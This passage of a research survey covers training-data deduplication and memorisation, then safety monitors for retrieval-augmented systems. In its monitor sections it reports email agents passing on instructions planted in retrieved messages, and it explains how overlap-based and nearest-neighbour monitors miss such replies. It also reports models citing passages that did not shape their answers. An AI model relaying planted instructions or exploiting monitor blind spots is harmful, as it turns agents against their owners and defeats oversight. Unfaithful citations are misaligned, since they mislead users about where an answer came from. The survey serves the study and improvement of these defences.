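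Newer test sets haven't solved the problem. *FiMMIA* (2025) examined several recent ones by training small classifiers on simple features of the texts or images, without using the model under test. Most of the sets still had severe differences between members and non-members, and it found only LAION-MI, an image set, mostly unaffected. The old evaluations have therefore been replaced mainly by an extra control. *FiMMIA* proposes running such a classifier on every test set and treating its score as the minimum a membership method has to beat.

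Developers can do better by choosing at random which texts to leave out before training begins. The two halves of MuSR are split this way, and results on them suggest a further limit on membership inference. After training on exact duplicates, Qwen3.5 answered 100% of the questions correctly in the duplicated half and 75% in the other, a difference that a good membership test might detect. After training on semantic duplicates, it answered 78% and 75% correctly. These duplicates raised both scores by more than 10 points but left little difference between the halves for such a test to detect.

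## Deduplicating near-copies, paraphrases and translations

Licence texts, product descriptions and news agency stories appear on thousands of websites, so a raw web corpus repeats many passages. Deduplication means deleting the extra copies before training. Developers do this partly because a model is more likely to reproduce a passage that appears often in its training data, which matters if the passage is private or under copyright. Repeated text also uses compute that could go to new text, and copies of benchmark questions can inflate test scores.

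Developers use the same tools for all of these purposes, but which copies matter depends on the purpose. Semantic duplicates of test items can raise a score even if they share little wording with the test, as in the MuSR experiments. A French translation of a news story probably won't make a model recite the English original, but it may teach the model little that the original didn't.

### Exact, near and semantic duplicates

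Katherine Lee and colleagues set the pattern for later work in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021). They sorted all the suffixes of a corpus, as OLMoTrace does, to place repeated strings next to each other, then deleted repeats of at least 50 tokens. According to *Merlin* (2026), this made verbatim memorisation about ten times rarer. In *Mosaic Memory* (2024), Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye report that the makers of the Dolma corpus instead looked up whole documents and paragraphs in a Bloom filter, a compact record of the text already seen.

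To find documents that are nearly the same, Lee and colleagues used MinHash, which estimates Jaccard similarity. Comparing the MinHash numbers of every pair would take too long for millions of documents, so such programs usually sort each document's numbers into groups and compare two documents only if they agree on a whole group. With b groups of r numbers, two documents of Jaccard similarity J agree on at least one group with probability

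1 − (1 − Jʳ)ᵇ.

*ManufactuBERT* (Armingaud and Besançon, 2025) used 20 groups of 20 hashes. This setting catches 93% of pairs with a similarity of 0.9, but only 21% at 0.8 and 2% at 0.7.

A few edits can take a near-copy below a similarity threshold. Deduplication for SlimPajama, a corpus of 627 billion tokens, removed documents whose 13-grams had a Jaccard similarity above 0.8 with another document's. Suppose someone copies a 1,000-token document and changes ten tokens, spaced well apart. Each change alters 13 of the 988 13-grams, so the two versions share 858 out of 1,118 distinct ones. Their similarity is 0.77, so both stay in the corpus.

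SemDeDup, which Amro Abbas and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares embeddings instead. As Armingaud and Besançon describe it, the program computes an embedding for each document, sorts the embeddings into clusters, and removes documents that are too close to another in the same cluster. They used 1,000 clusters and a distance threshold of 0.15, which normally means a cosine similarity above 0.85. If the clusters are equally large, the program compares each document with only a thousandth of the others. It will miss similar documents that fall into different clusters.

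### How much a near-copy adds to memorisation

Deleting exact copies would prevent recitation if models memorised only text repeated word for word. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, tested whether they do by using fuzzy duplicates, which are copies with some tokens replaced, inserted, removed or reordered.

They had Llama 2 write 200 passages of 100 tokens each and chose half of them at random. They inserted each chosen passage and nine fuzzy duplicates of it into a different public-domain book. They then trained an existing model on the 100 books for one pass. In most experiments, the model was GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters.

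They measured memorisation with membership inference, which tests how well the model's loss distinguishes passages it was trained on from passages it wasn't. Their main version divides this loss by Llama 2's loss on the same passage, to account for passages that are easy for any model to predict. They chose at random which passages to insert into the books, so dates and style couldn't reveal which ones were used in training. The test scored 0.96 with ten exact copies, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5. It scored 0.61 with one exact copy and nine versions in which every token was different.

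Shilov and colleagues then trained further models with between one and ten exact copies of each passage. This allowed them to express the effect of fuzzy duplicates as a number of exact ones. If the original and nine fuzzy duplicates produce the same score as ν exact copies, each fuzzy duplicate is worth

(ν − 1) / 9

of an exact copy. In one run with ten tokens replaced in each duplicate, ν was 6.36, so each duplicate was worth 5.36/9, or about 0.6. The table gives averages over five runs.

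| Tokens replaced, out of 100 | Worth of one fuzzy duplicate |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.19 |
| 75 | 0.08 |

*Merlin* puts the value of a near-copy at about 0.8 of an exact copy, but that figure applies only when about five tokens in a hundred differ. Results were similar for the three other models tested, from Google, Microsoft and Meta. With ten tokens in a hundred replaced, a near-copy was worth 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy in all four models.

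Noise between the fragments of a passage did surprisingly little to prevent memorisation. When the researchers split a passage into runs of 20 tokens and put ten random tokens between them, each duplicate was still worth 0.70. Scattering the same runs separately through the books gave 0.48, so the model was connecting fragments across the noise. Changing the order had a larger effect, and moving runs around so that 10% of all token pairs were in the wrong order reduced the value to about 0.53.

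These figures measure how well someone with access to the model's probabilities can tell that it saw a passage. Getting the model to recite the passage is harder. Shilov and colleagues gave the trained model the first 50 tokens of each passage and compared its continuation with the real one using BLEU, which measures n-gram overlap from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.175 after ten exact copies and 0.108 after fuzzy duplicates with ten replaced tokens. Near-copies therefore also contribute to recitation, but most of these passages were hard to extract even after exact repetition.

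### Paraphrases and memorisation

The replacement tokens in the experiments above came from the ten most likely suggestions of a masked language model, which fills gaps in text. Shilov and colleagues compared these with random replacements to see whether preserving meaning helped. With ten tokens replaced, a duplicate was worth 0.65 with likely replacements and 0.54 with random ones. Increasing the number of likely replacements from ten to 15 reduced the value slightly more, to 0.52.

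This comparison tests fluency more directly than meaning. For example, the most likely words to fill the gap in "The drug ___ the disease" might include both "cures" and "causes". So the researchers also asked three language models to paraphrase each passage.

| Version of the passage | Four-word sequences shared with the original | Worth of one duplicate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 7.7 | 0.13 |
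| Paraphrase by Mistral 7B | 15.5 | 0.21 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 29.4 | 0.34 |
| 15 random tokens replaced | – | 0.43 |
| 20 random tokens replaced | – | 0.34 |

(The sequences are four tokens long.) A passage corrupted by 15 random tokens increased memorisation more than any of the paraphrases did. The paraphrases that increased it most also kept the most original wording. With only three paraphrasing models, this pattern can't show that wording explains the whole effect, because a model that keeps more words may also keep more of the meaning. But it agrees with another test, in which the original passages were close to gibberish. Fuzzy duplicates of these passages increased memorisation about as much as those of ordinary text, although there was hardly any meaning to preserve.

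Shilov and colleagues call this result somewhat surprising, given how well language models handle meaning. It is less surprising because the score depends on the probability of the original tokens in their original order. Training on a synonym can even lower the score, as with "drug" and "medicine" in the output-layer calculation.

Word overlap is therefore close to the causal variable for verbatim memorisation. When the researchers changed the overlap and retrained the model, memorisation changed too. A developer who wants to prevent recitation should look for near-copies, because a filter for paraphrases would mostly remove the wrong documents. This finding doesn't extend to every kind of privacy. A paraphrase of a medical record still contains the diagnosis, and a model might learn the diagnosis without being able to recite the record, a possibility the experiments didn't test.

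### Near-copies in a deduplicated corpus

Shilov and colleagues also looked for fuzzy duplicates in SlimPajama, whose makers had already removed almost half of the original data as duplicates. They took 100 sequences that each occurred about 1,000 times in the corpus, scanned 5% of the data for similar ones, and scaled up the counts. On average, a sequence had about 3,000 other versions within ten edits and more than 20,000 within 50. Many of these come from templates. Wikipedia's articles about French communes, for example, are nearly identical except for the name and a few facts.

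They then estimated that if repeated strings of 50 tokens were also removed, about 2,500 fuzzy duplicates per sequence would survive within 20 edits, and about 6,000 within 30. A lower limit, such as 20 tokens, would catch more, but it would also cut common phrases out of the middle of documents.

The researchers chose sequences that they expected to have many near-copies, so the counts don't describe typical text. Such sequences are still numerous enough to matter, since more than 700,000 sequences occur at least 1,000 times in SlimPajama. The same problem affects unlearning, where a developer tries to make a trained model forget a particular document. Removing that document's effect may achieve little if the model also learned the same string from thousands of slightly different versions.

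### Gradients of translated documents

The argument for removing paraphrases and translations is different. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* that whether two documents are duplicates depends on the model that trains on them. If both documents change the model's parameters in the same direction, the second adds little to the first, even if they share no words.

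They took 1,000 educational web pages and made separate versions of each by translating it into Chinese, French and German, deleting 5% of the words, replacing 5% of the characters, or capitalising every other letter. For a range of models, they computed the gradient of the loss on the original and on each altered version, and compared the two by cosine similarity. They used pairs of unrelated English pages as a baseline.

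In the smaller and weaker models, gradients depended mostly on language and capitalisation. For several of the changes, the gradients of a page and its altered version were no more alike than those of two unrelated English pages, and sometimes less alike. In stronger models, the gradients of altered versions were consistently closer to the original's than those of unrelated pages were. The same shift happened during training, and larger models needed fewer steps to reach a given level. This fits Anthropic's influence experiments, in which the influential sequences became more abstract as models grew.

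The baseline makes the result for translations more convincing. Two English pages share a language and many common words, which should make their gradients more alike. If a Chinese translation is still closer to the original than another English page is, something else must explain it. Names, numbers and formulas often survive translation and may be part of the explanation. But small models process the same text, so these shared elements can't easily explain why the similarity grows with capability.

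Kazdan and colleagues' test supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that semantic duplicates increasingly act like exact ones. They tested whether a translation has a higher gradient cosine with the original than an unrelated page does. An exact duplicate has a cosine of 1, but a translation could pass this test with a cosine far below that.

### Near neighbours in 192 million documents

Kazdan and colleagues also studied whether semantic duplicates become more common as a corpus grows. They embedded all 192 million documents in FineWeb-Edu-Dedup, a deduplicated collection of educational web pages, and drew samples of 10,000 to 100 million documents. In each sample they measured how close a document was, on average, to its nearest neighbour.

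Nearest neighbours get closer as a sample grows because the space fills up. If the embeddings were spread evenly over a sphere, the average gap between neighbours (1 minus their cosine similarity) would shrink in proportion to N^(−2/d), where N is the number of documents and d is the dimension. The measured gap followed a power law of this kind for samples of up to about a million documents, but shrank much faster beyond ten million. In a corpus of 44 million documents written by a language model, this faster shrinking began at a sample size about ten times smaller, which suggests that synthetic text is less varied.

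Such a change might appear because a larger sample is more likely to include a document's close relatives. Suppose that every document has one close relative among the 192 million. A random sample of one million will contain that relative about 0.5% of the time, and a sample of 100 million about 52% of the time. The average therefore mostly reflects background neighbours in small samples and increasingly reflects close relatives in large ones.

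These close neighbours are not necessarily paraphrases. Pages that share a template also have similar embeddings, and SlimPajama shows how many such pages can survive deduplication. The study therefore shows that large corpora contain more close neighbours than small samples would suggest, but it does not show how many of them have the same meaning in different words.

### Effective sample size

To estimate how much such duplicates reduce the value of a dataset, Kazdan and colleagues derive an effective sample size. They assume that a model trains on n documents, each expressing one of K equally common meanings chosen at random. Let σ² be the expected squared length of the difference between a document's gradient and the average gradient over all possible documents. They assume that the expected inner product of two documents' differences is ρσ² if the documents have the same meaning and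 zero otherwise.

The n remainders form n(n − 1) ordered pairs, and each pair shares a meaning with probability 1/K. The average of the remainders therefore has an expected squared length of

(1/n²) · [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²/K] = (σ²/n) · [1 + ρ(n − 1)/K].

For m unrelated documents, it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of documents,

m = n / [1 + ρ(n − 1)/K].

The value of ρ is 0 if a shared meaning has no effect on the gradient and 1 if it determines the gradient completely. The table shows the result for 100,000 distinct meanings.

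| ρ | Effective documents, n = 1,000,000 | Effective documents, n = 2,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 500,000 | 667,000 |
| 0.3 | 250,000 | 286,000 |
| 0.9 | 100,000 | 105,000 |

Doubling the data adds about 167,000 effective documents when ρ is 0.1 and only about 5,000 when it is 0.9. The number of effective documents can't exceed K/ρ, however much data the developer adds. If ρ rises with a model's capability, as the gradient test suggests, the same corpus contains fewer effective documents for a more capable model.

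The formula describes how noisy the average gradient is at one moment in training. It doesn't predict a model's final loss without further assumptions. The cosines from the gradient test also can't be used directly as values of ρ, because Kazdan and colleagues computed them without first subtracting the average gradient.

### Memorisation and redundancy

Shilov and colleagues found that paraphrases contribute little to memorisation, while Kazdan and colleagues argue that they come to act like duplicates. The results are compatible because the first concerns memorisation and the second concerns redundancy. To recite a passage, a model must produce the right token at every position, including many arbitrary choices of wording that a paraphrase doesn't reinforce. A document is redundant to the extent that other documents have already had the same overall effect on the model's parameters.

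The two effects are related, however. To a first approximation, a training step of size η on a document x′ lowers the loss on another document x by

η · g(x) · g(x′),

where g is the gradient of the loss. If the two gradients are equally long and have a cosine of 0.3, a step on the paraphrase lowers the loss on the original wording by 0.3 times as much as a step on the original would. That is about what a GPT-4o paraphrase was worth in the memorisation experiment.

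A similarity of this size can add little to memorisation but greatly reduce the effective size of a corpus. If a paraphrase has a worth of 0.3, three paraphrases do slightly less for memorisation than one exact copy. But with a ρ of 0.3 and ten documents for every meaning, a corpus of a million documents is worth only 250,000, because small overlaps add up across many versions of each idea. Worth and ρ are different quantities, so this compares only their scale.

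Model size may also explain some of the difference. Shilov and colleagues tested models with at most 2.7 billion parameters, and they added the passages to models that were already trained. They acknowledge that meaning might matter more in larger models trained from scratch. Relative to exact duplicates, fuzzy duplicates led to slightly more memorisation in their smallest model, with 125 million parameters, than in larger versions of the same model. This is consistent with the finding that small models respond more to surface form.

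### What repetition costs

Kazdan and colleagues didn't have the resources to train models large enough to recognise semantic duplicates, so they used exact repeats as a stand-in. They trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on documents drawn at random, with replacement, from pools of 100,000 to 100 million documents. The smallest models did about as well with a limited pool as with fresh data, but the larger models' loss on new text was well above what the small models' results predicted.

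These runs show that experiments on small models can miss the harm from repetition. Kazdan and colleagues call exact repeats a worst case, so paraphrases or translations may not do as much harm. The larger models also trained on more text, so with a fixed pool, a model ten times as large trained on each document about ten times as often.

The fitted results support the theory less than Kazdan and colleagues suggest. A formula that let the penalty grow faster with compute fitted better, and they take this as a sign that ρ increases with scale. But two exact copies have identical gradients in a model of any size, so ρ should have been 1 throughout these runs, and something else must explain the faster growth.

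They also estimated the number of distinct documents from embeddings alone, using the average similarity of nearest neighbours. Their loss predictions were off by 0.90% on average with this estimate and by 0.77% with the true number. Exact repeats are the easiest case for such a method because their embeddings are identical. For paraphrases, someone would first have to measure how similar two versions of the same document usually are.

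In June 2026, several of the same researchers published a more controlled study of exact repeats, *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026). They kept total compute fixed, always devoted 10% of the training tokens to repeated documents, and varied only how often each one appeared, from a large set repeated a few times to a small set repeated thousands of times.

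The damage was greatest between the extremes of a few repeats of a large pool and many repeats of a tiny one. The worst case was about 155 repeats of 4.5 million tokens for a model with 344 million parameters, and about 1,400 repeats of 50,000 tokens for one with 34 million. Chudnovsky and colleagues found the same pattern in a simple linear regression with duplicated data points, so it doesn't depend on language models specifically. Their explanation is that a few repeats have little influence, and a model can memorise a tiny pool without much harm to the rest of what it learns. A medium-sized pool has a strong influence but is too large to memorise without more harm.

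At worst, repetition raised the loss on new text by 1–4%. Because loss falls slowly as compute increases, the worst setting for the largest model was equivalent to wasting a third of the compute. That estimate comes from a curve fitted to only six models, and Chudnovsky and colleagues are more confident that a peak exists than they are about its exact height.

The percentage of duplicated text in a corpus is therefore a poor measure of how much harm the duplication does. Repetition can also be nearly harmless. Chudnovsky and colleagues cite earlier work by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, in which training on an entire corpus up to about four times worked almost as well as using new data.

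### Semantic deduplication in practice

Direct evidence on removing semantic duplicates is limited. According to Shilov and colleagues, SemDeDup reported efficiency gains of up to 15% for small language models, and better results than with exact deduplication.

Armingaud and Besançon tried SemDeDup on 21 million web documents about manufacturing, which they used to adapt RoBERTa, an older model that fills in missing words. They first removed near-copies with MinHash and then applied SemDeDup. Together, these steps deleted about 80% of the documents and cut training time by 33%.

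| | All documents | After MinHash and SemDeDup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents | about 21 million | about 4.5 million |
| Recognising technical terms (average of six tests) | 82.45 | 82.63 |
| Classifying sentences, relations and patents (average of three tests) | 84.85 | 85.03 |

Armingaud and Besançon credit SemDeDup with the improvement, but they did not train a model on data deduplicated with MinHash alone. Their original web corpus had been deduplicated only within each crawl, so it probably contained many pages that were identical or differed by a few words. MinHash may therefore account for most of the improvement. Still, they discarded four fifths of the collection without lowering the average scores.

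Other results suggest that semantic deduplication can discard useful text. Frias's reversed instruction about the study drug had a cosine similarity to the original far above the 0.85 threshold that Armingaud and Besançon used. In a long document, a single reversed instruction would probably change the embedding even less. SemDeDup could then keep a guideline and delete its correction, or the other way round. Neither study tested how often this happens in real corpora.

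Different versions of the same content can also be worth keeping. Spiesberger and colleagues generated semantic duplicates of MBPP tasks, which improved a model's score on a different programming benchmark, while exact copies didn't. A model may learn few new facts from the French translation of an English article, but it needs French text to learn to write French.

Shilov and colleagues suspect that removing near-copies in wording more strictly would improve training efficiency more than semantic deduplication would, but Kazdan and colleagues expect semantic duplicates to matter more as models grow. To settle this, someone would have to train large models on semantically deduplicated data and compare them with models trained on equally large datasets from which only near-copies had been removed. Kazdan and colleagues list training on semantically deduplicated data as future work.

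## Monitoring replies by their overlap with retrieved text

Unlike deduplication, some safety tools run while a model is in use, comparing its replies or the requests it receives with texts that a search program has retrieved. Many of them monitor systems that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program finds passages related to the user's request and adds them to the model's prompt. Heavy overlap between a passage and the reply might mean that the model has passed on instructions hidden in the passage, while little overlap might mean that it has invented its answer. Researchers can test both inferences by changing the passages or observing what happens after the reply.

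### Word overlap in DonkeyRail

An AI agent that handles email may retrieve a message containing instructions meant for the agent rather than its owner. If the agent copies those instructions into its reply, the next agent that reads it may follow them. Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi studied messages that spread between email assistants in this way. Their public code includes DonkeyRail, a monitor that flags replies that repeat retrieved emails.

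DonkeyRail compares the reply with each of ten retrieved records, using three scores that run from 0 to 1. BLEU combines the shares of the reply's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the record. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has l words and the texts have m and n words, ROUGE-L is 2l/(m + n). METEOR matches single words, including words with the same stem and listed synonyms, and subtracts a penalty if the matches are scattered or out of order. DonkeyRail keeps the highest value of each score across the ten records and computes

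p = σ(−7.57 + 8.43 · BLEU − 3.16 · ROUGE-L + 18.38 · METEOR), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

DonkeyRail flags the reply if p is at least 0.5. Suppose a record contains only "The drug cures the disease" and the reply is "The disease cures the drug". BLEU is 0 because the two share no three-word sequence, while ROUGE-L is 0.6 and METEOR is 0.74. The resulting p is about 0.985, so DonkeyRail would flag the reply for copying the record, even though the reply contradicts it.

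In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) tested DonkeyRail against a measure of behaviour that doesn't depend on wording. In each trial, an untrusted record asked an email agent to add seven to a ticket number and to pass the request on. Two more agents then each received the previous agent's reply and a new ticket number. Xiao counted the first reply as having an effect only if both later agents gave the correct sum for their own tickets, so copying an earlier result was not enough. DonkeyRail missed 8 of the 19 replies that affected later agents.

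Xiao also ran DonkeyRail on legitimate replies from two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, with 192 replies from each model and 48 for each task. The records in the tasks were harmless, and users had requested any copying involved.

| Task | Luna: completed | Luna: flagged | Sol: completed | Sol: flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acknowledge a message | 48 | 0 | 48 | 0 |
| Quote a record | 22 | 37 | 47 | 48 |
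| Paraphrase a record | 44 | 2 | 47 | 2 |
| Reuse a template | 8 | 31 | 46 | 48 |
| Total | 122 | 70 | 188 | 98 |

DonkeyRail flagged every quotation and every reused template that a model had completed correctly, 30 from Luna and 93 from Sol. Sol caused more false alarms because it followed the instructions better. If the system had blocked every flagged reply, Sol's completed tasks would have fallen from 188 to 93.

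Half of these tasks called for copying, so the totals don't show how often DonkeyRail would raise false alarms on ordinary email. It flagged only 29 of 1,500 harmless replies on its makers' test set. An overlap monitor's false positive rate depends heavily on how much legitimate copying its users do.

Xiao used a separate set of 192 legitimate replies to choose a higher threshold for each model, and the new thresholds flagged none of them. The test replies came from requests and records in different formats. On these, the higher thresholds still flagged 15 of Luna's replies and 69 of Sol's, and they caught only one of the 19 replies that had affected later agents. Part of the difficulty may be that a copied record pushes p very close to 1. In an earlier run, the stricter threshold was 0.99998, which leaves little room to separate one reply from another.

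### Good rankings on the wrong label

DonkeyRail had an almost perfect AUC of 0.998 on its makers' test set. The AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. But the positive examples in that test set were exactly the replies that contained a certain phrase. When Xiao used the replies that affected later agents as positives and the legitimate replies as negatives, the AUC was 0.64, and in the earlier run it was 0.41. These tests also used different replies from the original, so the change of label may not explain the whole drop.

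Xiao proves that even a perfect AUC on a label based on text guarantees nothing about the AUC on behaviour. Suppose that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the text label is positive whenever the score is above 0.5. The detector then ranks the text label perfectly. Now suppose that harmful behaviour agrees with the text label in a share a of cases, whatever the score. Half of the replies are then harmful. A harmful reply scores in the upper half with probability a, and a harmless one with probability 1 − a. The harmful reply scores higher if it is in the upper half and the harmless one is in the lower half, which has probability a². If both are in the same half, which has probability 2a(1 − a), either is equally likely to score higher. Therefore

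AUC on behaviour = a² + ½ · 2a(1 − a) = a.

With 60% agreement the detector's AUC on the behaviour is 0.6, and with no agreement it is 0, although its score and its AUC on the text label stay the same. A text label may still be a good guide to behaviour, but someone has to measure both on the same replies to find out.

Many studies of hallucination, in which a model states something false or unsupported, label an answer as a hallucination if its ROUGE-L overlap with a reference answer is below 0.3. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared this label with a language model's judgment of factual correctness. The choice of label can greatly change a detector's measured performance. For Mistral on one set of questions, a detector based on how improbable an answer is to the model that wrote it had an AUC of 0.852 with the overlap label and 0.584 with the judge's label. For Llama on another set,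 the same detector did slightly better with the judge's label.

The judge is also a proxy, but it matched human annotators more closely than the overlap label did, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.72 compared with 0.14. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which the judge and the overlap label disagreed, so these figures probably exaggerate the gap for ordinary answers.

### Permission and context

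Xiao also proves that a monitor can't always tell from the text whether a reply is permitted. For example, company policy may allow an agent to send a customer's phone number to a colleague who works on the customer's account, but not to other colleagues. If the monitor receives only the request, the retrieved records and the reply, and these are identical in both cases, it must treat the cases alike and be wrong in one of them. A better measure of meaning can't help, because the text doesn't show whether the colleague works on the account.

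The remedy is to give the monitor the policy. Xiao cites two systems, Fides and CaMeL, that track where data came from and check explicit permissions before the agent acts. The false alarms on quotations occur because DonkeyRail's scores don't depend on the request, which allowed the copying in those tasks.

More context can also make a monitor less reliable. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models as guardrails, which classify requests or replies as safe or unsafe. Each guardrail received 6,795 harmful requests, first alone and then with five harmless Wikipedia passages attached. The passages changed the verdict on the request in 11% of cases on average, and 72% of those changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. Verdicts on replies changed in 8% of cases. One passage had nearly as much effect as ten, so length alone probably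 isn't the cause.

### Nearest neighbours among known attacks

Some monitors compare a request with a store of examples. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes a common design. The developer collects known attacks, computes an embedding e(d) for each one, and flags a request x if

s(x) = max cos(e(x), e(d))

exceeds a threshold, where the maximum runs over all the stored attacks. Unlike a classifier trained on labelled prompts, this monitor can cover a new attack without retraining, because the developer only has to add it to the store. The paper also lists the ability to recognise paraphrases as an advantage.

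Adding an attack example to the store can never lower a request's maximum similarity to the stored attacks. At a fixed threshold, as the store grows, the number of harmless requests flagged can therefore rise but not fall, and the same is true of attacks. *Class-RAG* (2024) describes a system that also keeps a store of safe examples. It retrieves the nearest examples from both stores, and a fine-tuned language model uses them to classify the request. A harmless request that resembles an attack can then also match a safe example.

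A nearest-neighbour monitor also depends on having a suitable stored example to compare with. *Send a SCOUT First* (2026) looked up the ten stored examples closest to each request in its test set. These ten included an example of the same type for 99% of harmless requests but only 67% of attacks, and the figure was lowest for attack types with few stored examples.

A test can hide this weakness if its attacks resemble the store. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) includes a detector that partly relies on a document's similarity to eight handwritten examples. Those examples paraphrase the attacks used in the test, so good results would be weak evidence that the detector can recognise unfamiliar attacks.

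### What embedding search prefers

RAG systems and nearest-neighbour monitors often use dense retrieval (searching by embedding). Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, built pairs of documents that differed in one respect and recorded which document in each pair several retrievers scored higher. The retrievers preferred documents that were shorter, gave the answer earlier, repeated the name in the question, or spelled it as the question did ("Seyhun", not "Seyhoun"). These preferences were often more consistent than the preference for a document that contained the answer.

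Fayyaz and colleagues then combined the biases. For a question about who published a video game, one document repeated the game's title without naming the publisher, and the other named the publisher in the middle of sentences about a Nigerian town. Across 250 such questions, the retrievers chose the document with the answer less than 10% of the time. A language model that received the documents the retrievers preferred performed 34% worse than one that received no documents. Fayyaz and colleagues designed these pairs to exploit the biases, so the failure rate in an ordinary collection is probably much lower.

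Newer embedding models have trouble when all the documents in a collection resemble one another. Cho and Lee (2026), in *RARE*, wrote questions that require one to four separate facts and counted how often the top ten results included all of them. They accepted any passage that stated a needed fact, not just the one they had used to write the question.

| Collection | Average cosine similarity of passages | BM25 | OpenAI embeddings |
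| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia | 0.09 | 44% | 86% |
| Patents | 0.29 | 56% | 61% |
| Financial reports | 0.35 | 36% | 43% |
| US legal code | 0.41 | 28% | 37% |

The embedding model led keyword search by 42 points on Wikipedia but by 6 to 10 points elsewhere. On questions that needed four facts, a strong retriever succeeded 66% of the time on Wikipedia, 28% on patents and 5% on the legal code. The collections also differ in subject and vocabulary, so similarity between passages may not be the only cause of these differences.

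Having a language model judge each document's relevance can improve the ranking. Tatar and Şener (2026), in *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval*, searched 5,183 scientific abstracts for evidence on 300 claims. Embeddings alone scored 0.64 on a measure of ranking quality that runs from 0 to 1. When a language model judged the relevance of the top 50 abstracts for each claim, the score rose to 0.75 with one model and 0.78 with another. The better model took about three seconds per claim, compared with 0.06 seconds for the embedding search. Judging couldn't recover abstracts that the embedding search had missed. The models also counted contradicting evidence as relevant, so a highly ranked abstract didn't necessarily support the claim.

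### Detecting hallucinations by similarity

A hallucination monitor can measure how similar a reply is to each retrieved passage and flag replies that aren't similar enough to any of them. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) tested a detector that combines embeddings with two other measures of resemblance. Sinha set it to catch about 95% of hallucinations, then counted how many accurate replies it flagged.

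| Source of the hallucinations | Accurate replies flagged |
| --- | --- |
| Answers taken from other questions | 0% |
| Biographies written by GPT-3 | 50% |
| Replies by six models (RAGTruth) | 88% |
| Errors written by ChatGPT (HaluEval) | 100% |

Flagging 95% of replies at random would also catch 95% of the hallucinations, along with 95% of the accurate replies. The detector was no better than random flagging on HaluEval and only slightly better on RAGTruth. The GPT-3 figure is uncertain because only about 8% of those biographies were accurate. Using embeddings alone did not help on HaluEval. A typical error there kept the subject and style of the source but misstated a detail, whereas an answer to a different question was easy to recognise.

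When GPT-4o mini judged the HaluEval replies, it flagged only 7% of the accurate ones. That rate isn't directly comparable with the embedding detector's, because GPT-4o mini caught only 67% of the hallucinations. Sinha estimates that an embedding detector set to catch 67% would still flag 78% of accurate replies, so GPT-4o mini is clearly better.

Embeddings can be more useful for comparing a model's answers with one another. If a model gives very different answers when asked the same question several times, it is more likely to be guessing. *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)* (2026) used embeddings to measure this disagreement across 30 combinations of models and datasets. Its method detected hallucinations about as well as methods that use an entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another. Repeated answers to one question probably differ mainly in content, so comparing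 their embeddings gives more information about disagreement than comparing an answer with a long source document.

### Citations that support an answer without having shaped it

Many RAG systems add citations to their answers, and tools check whether each cited passage supports the sentence it is attached to. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) calls such a citation correct if the passage supports the sentence, and faithful only if the passage also had a causal effect on it. For example, a model might answer "Berlin" without using the retrieved text, then cite a passage that says Berlin is the capital of Germany, which would make the citation correct but not faithful.

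Wallat and colleagues looked for unfaithful citations by taking short phrases from the answers of Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model, and appending them to other passages. They then asked the questions again. The model cited the altered passage in 57% of cases when the passage was relevant but previously uncited, and in 12% when it came from a random document.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a 7-billion-parameter model. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. They appended four words of that answer to a Batman cartoon's plot summary that doesn't mention Ledger. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead. This happened for 9% to 15% of cited sentences on three sets of questions about Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based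 on other web pages.

They also counted how often the model cited the same passage without the added words, a control that Wallat and colleagues had lacked. This control rate is zero by construction for previously uncited passages and 100% for passages the answer already cited for another sentence. The raw rate of 79% to 90% for the already cited passages therefore reflected how Khan and Bhuyan had chosen them, and the added words had lowered the rate from 100%.

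These experiments show that shared words can cause a model to cite a passage, but the original citation could still have been faithful, since the model may have relied on the Ledger article the first time. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that after the change, the cartoon summary did contain the words in the answer, so citing it could count as following the instruction to use the passages. Further training that rewarded only correct answers didn't improve the results in any of the three models they tested.

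*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested more directly whether an answer depends on the passages. The researchers replaced a date or other value with a false one everywhere in the passages and asked again. If the model still gave the original value, that value must have come from the model's parameters. This happened for 1.2% of claims with the smallest model and 15.7% with Llama 3.1 8B. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of these claims carried a citation, about the same share as for claims taken from the passages.

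The rates depend on how the experimenter changes the passages. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters gave the original date in 4.6% of cases when Abbas and colleagues moved dates by two to five years, and in 16.3% when they moved them by more than a century. The test also forces a conflict between the passages and what the model learned in training, so it can't show which of the two the model relies on when they agree.

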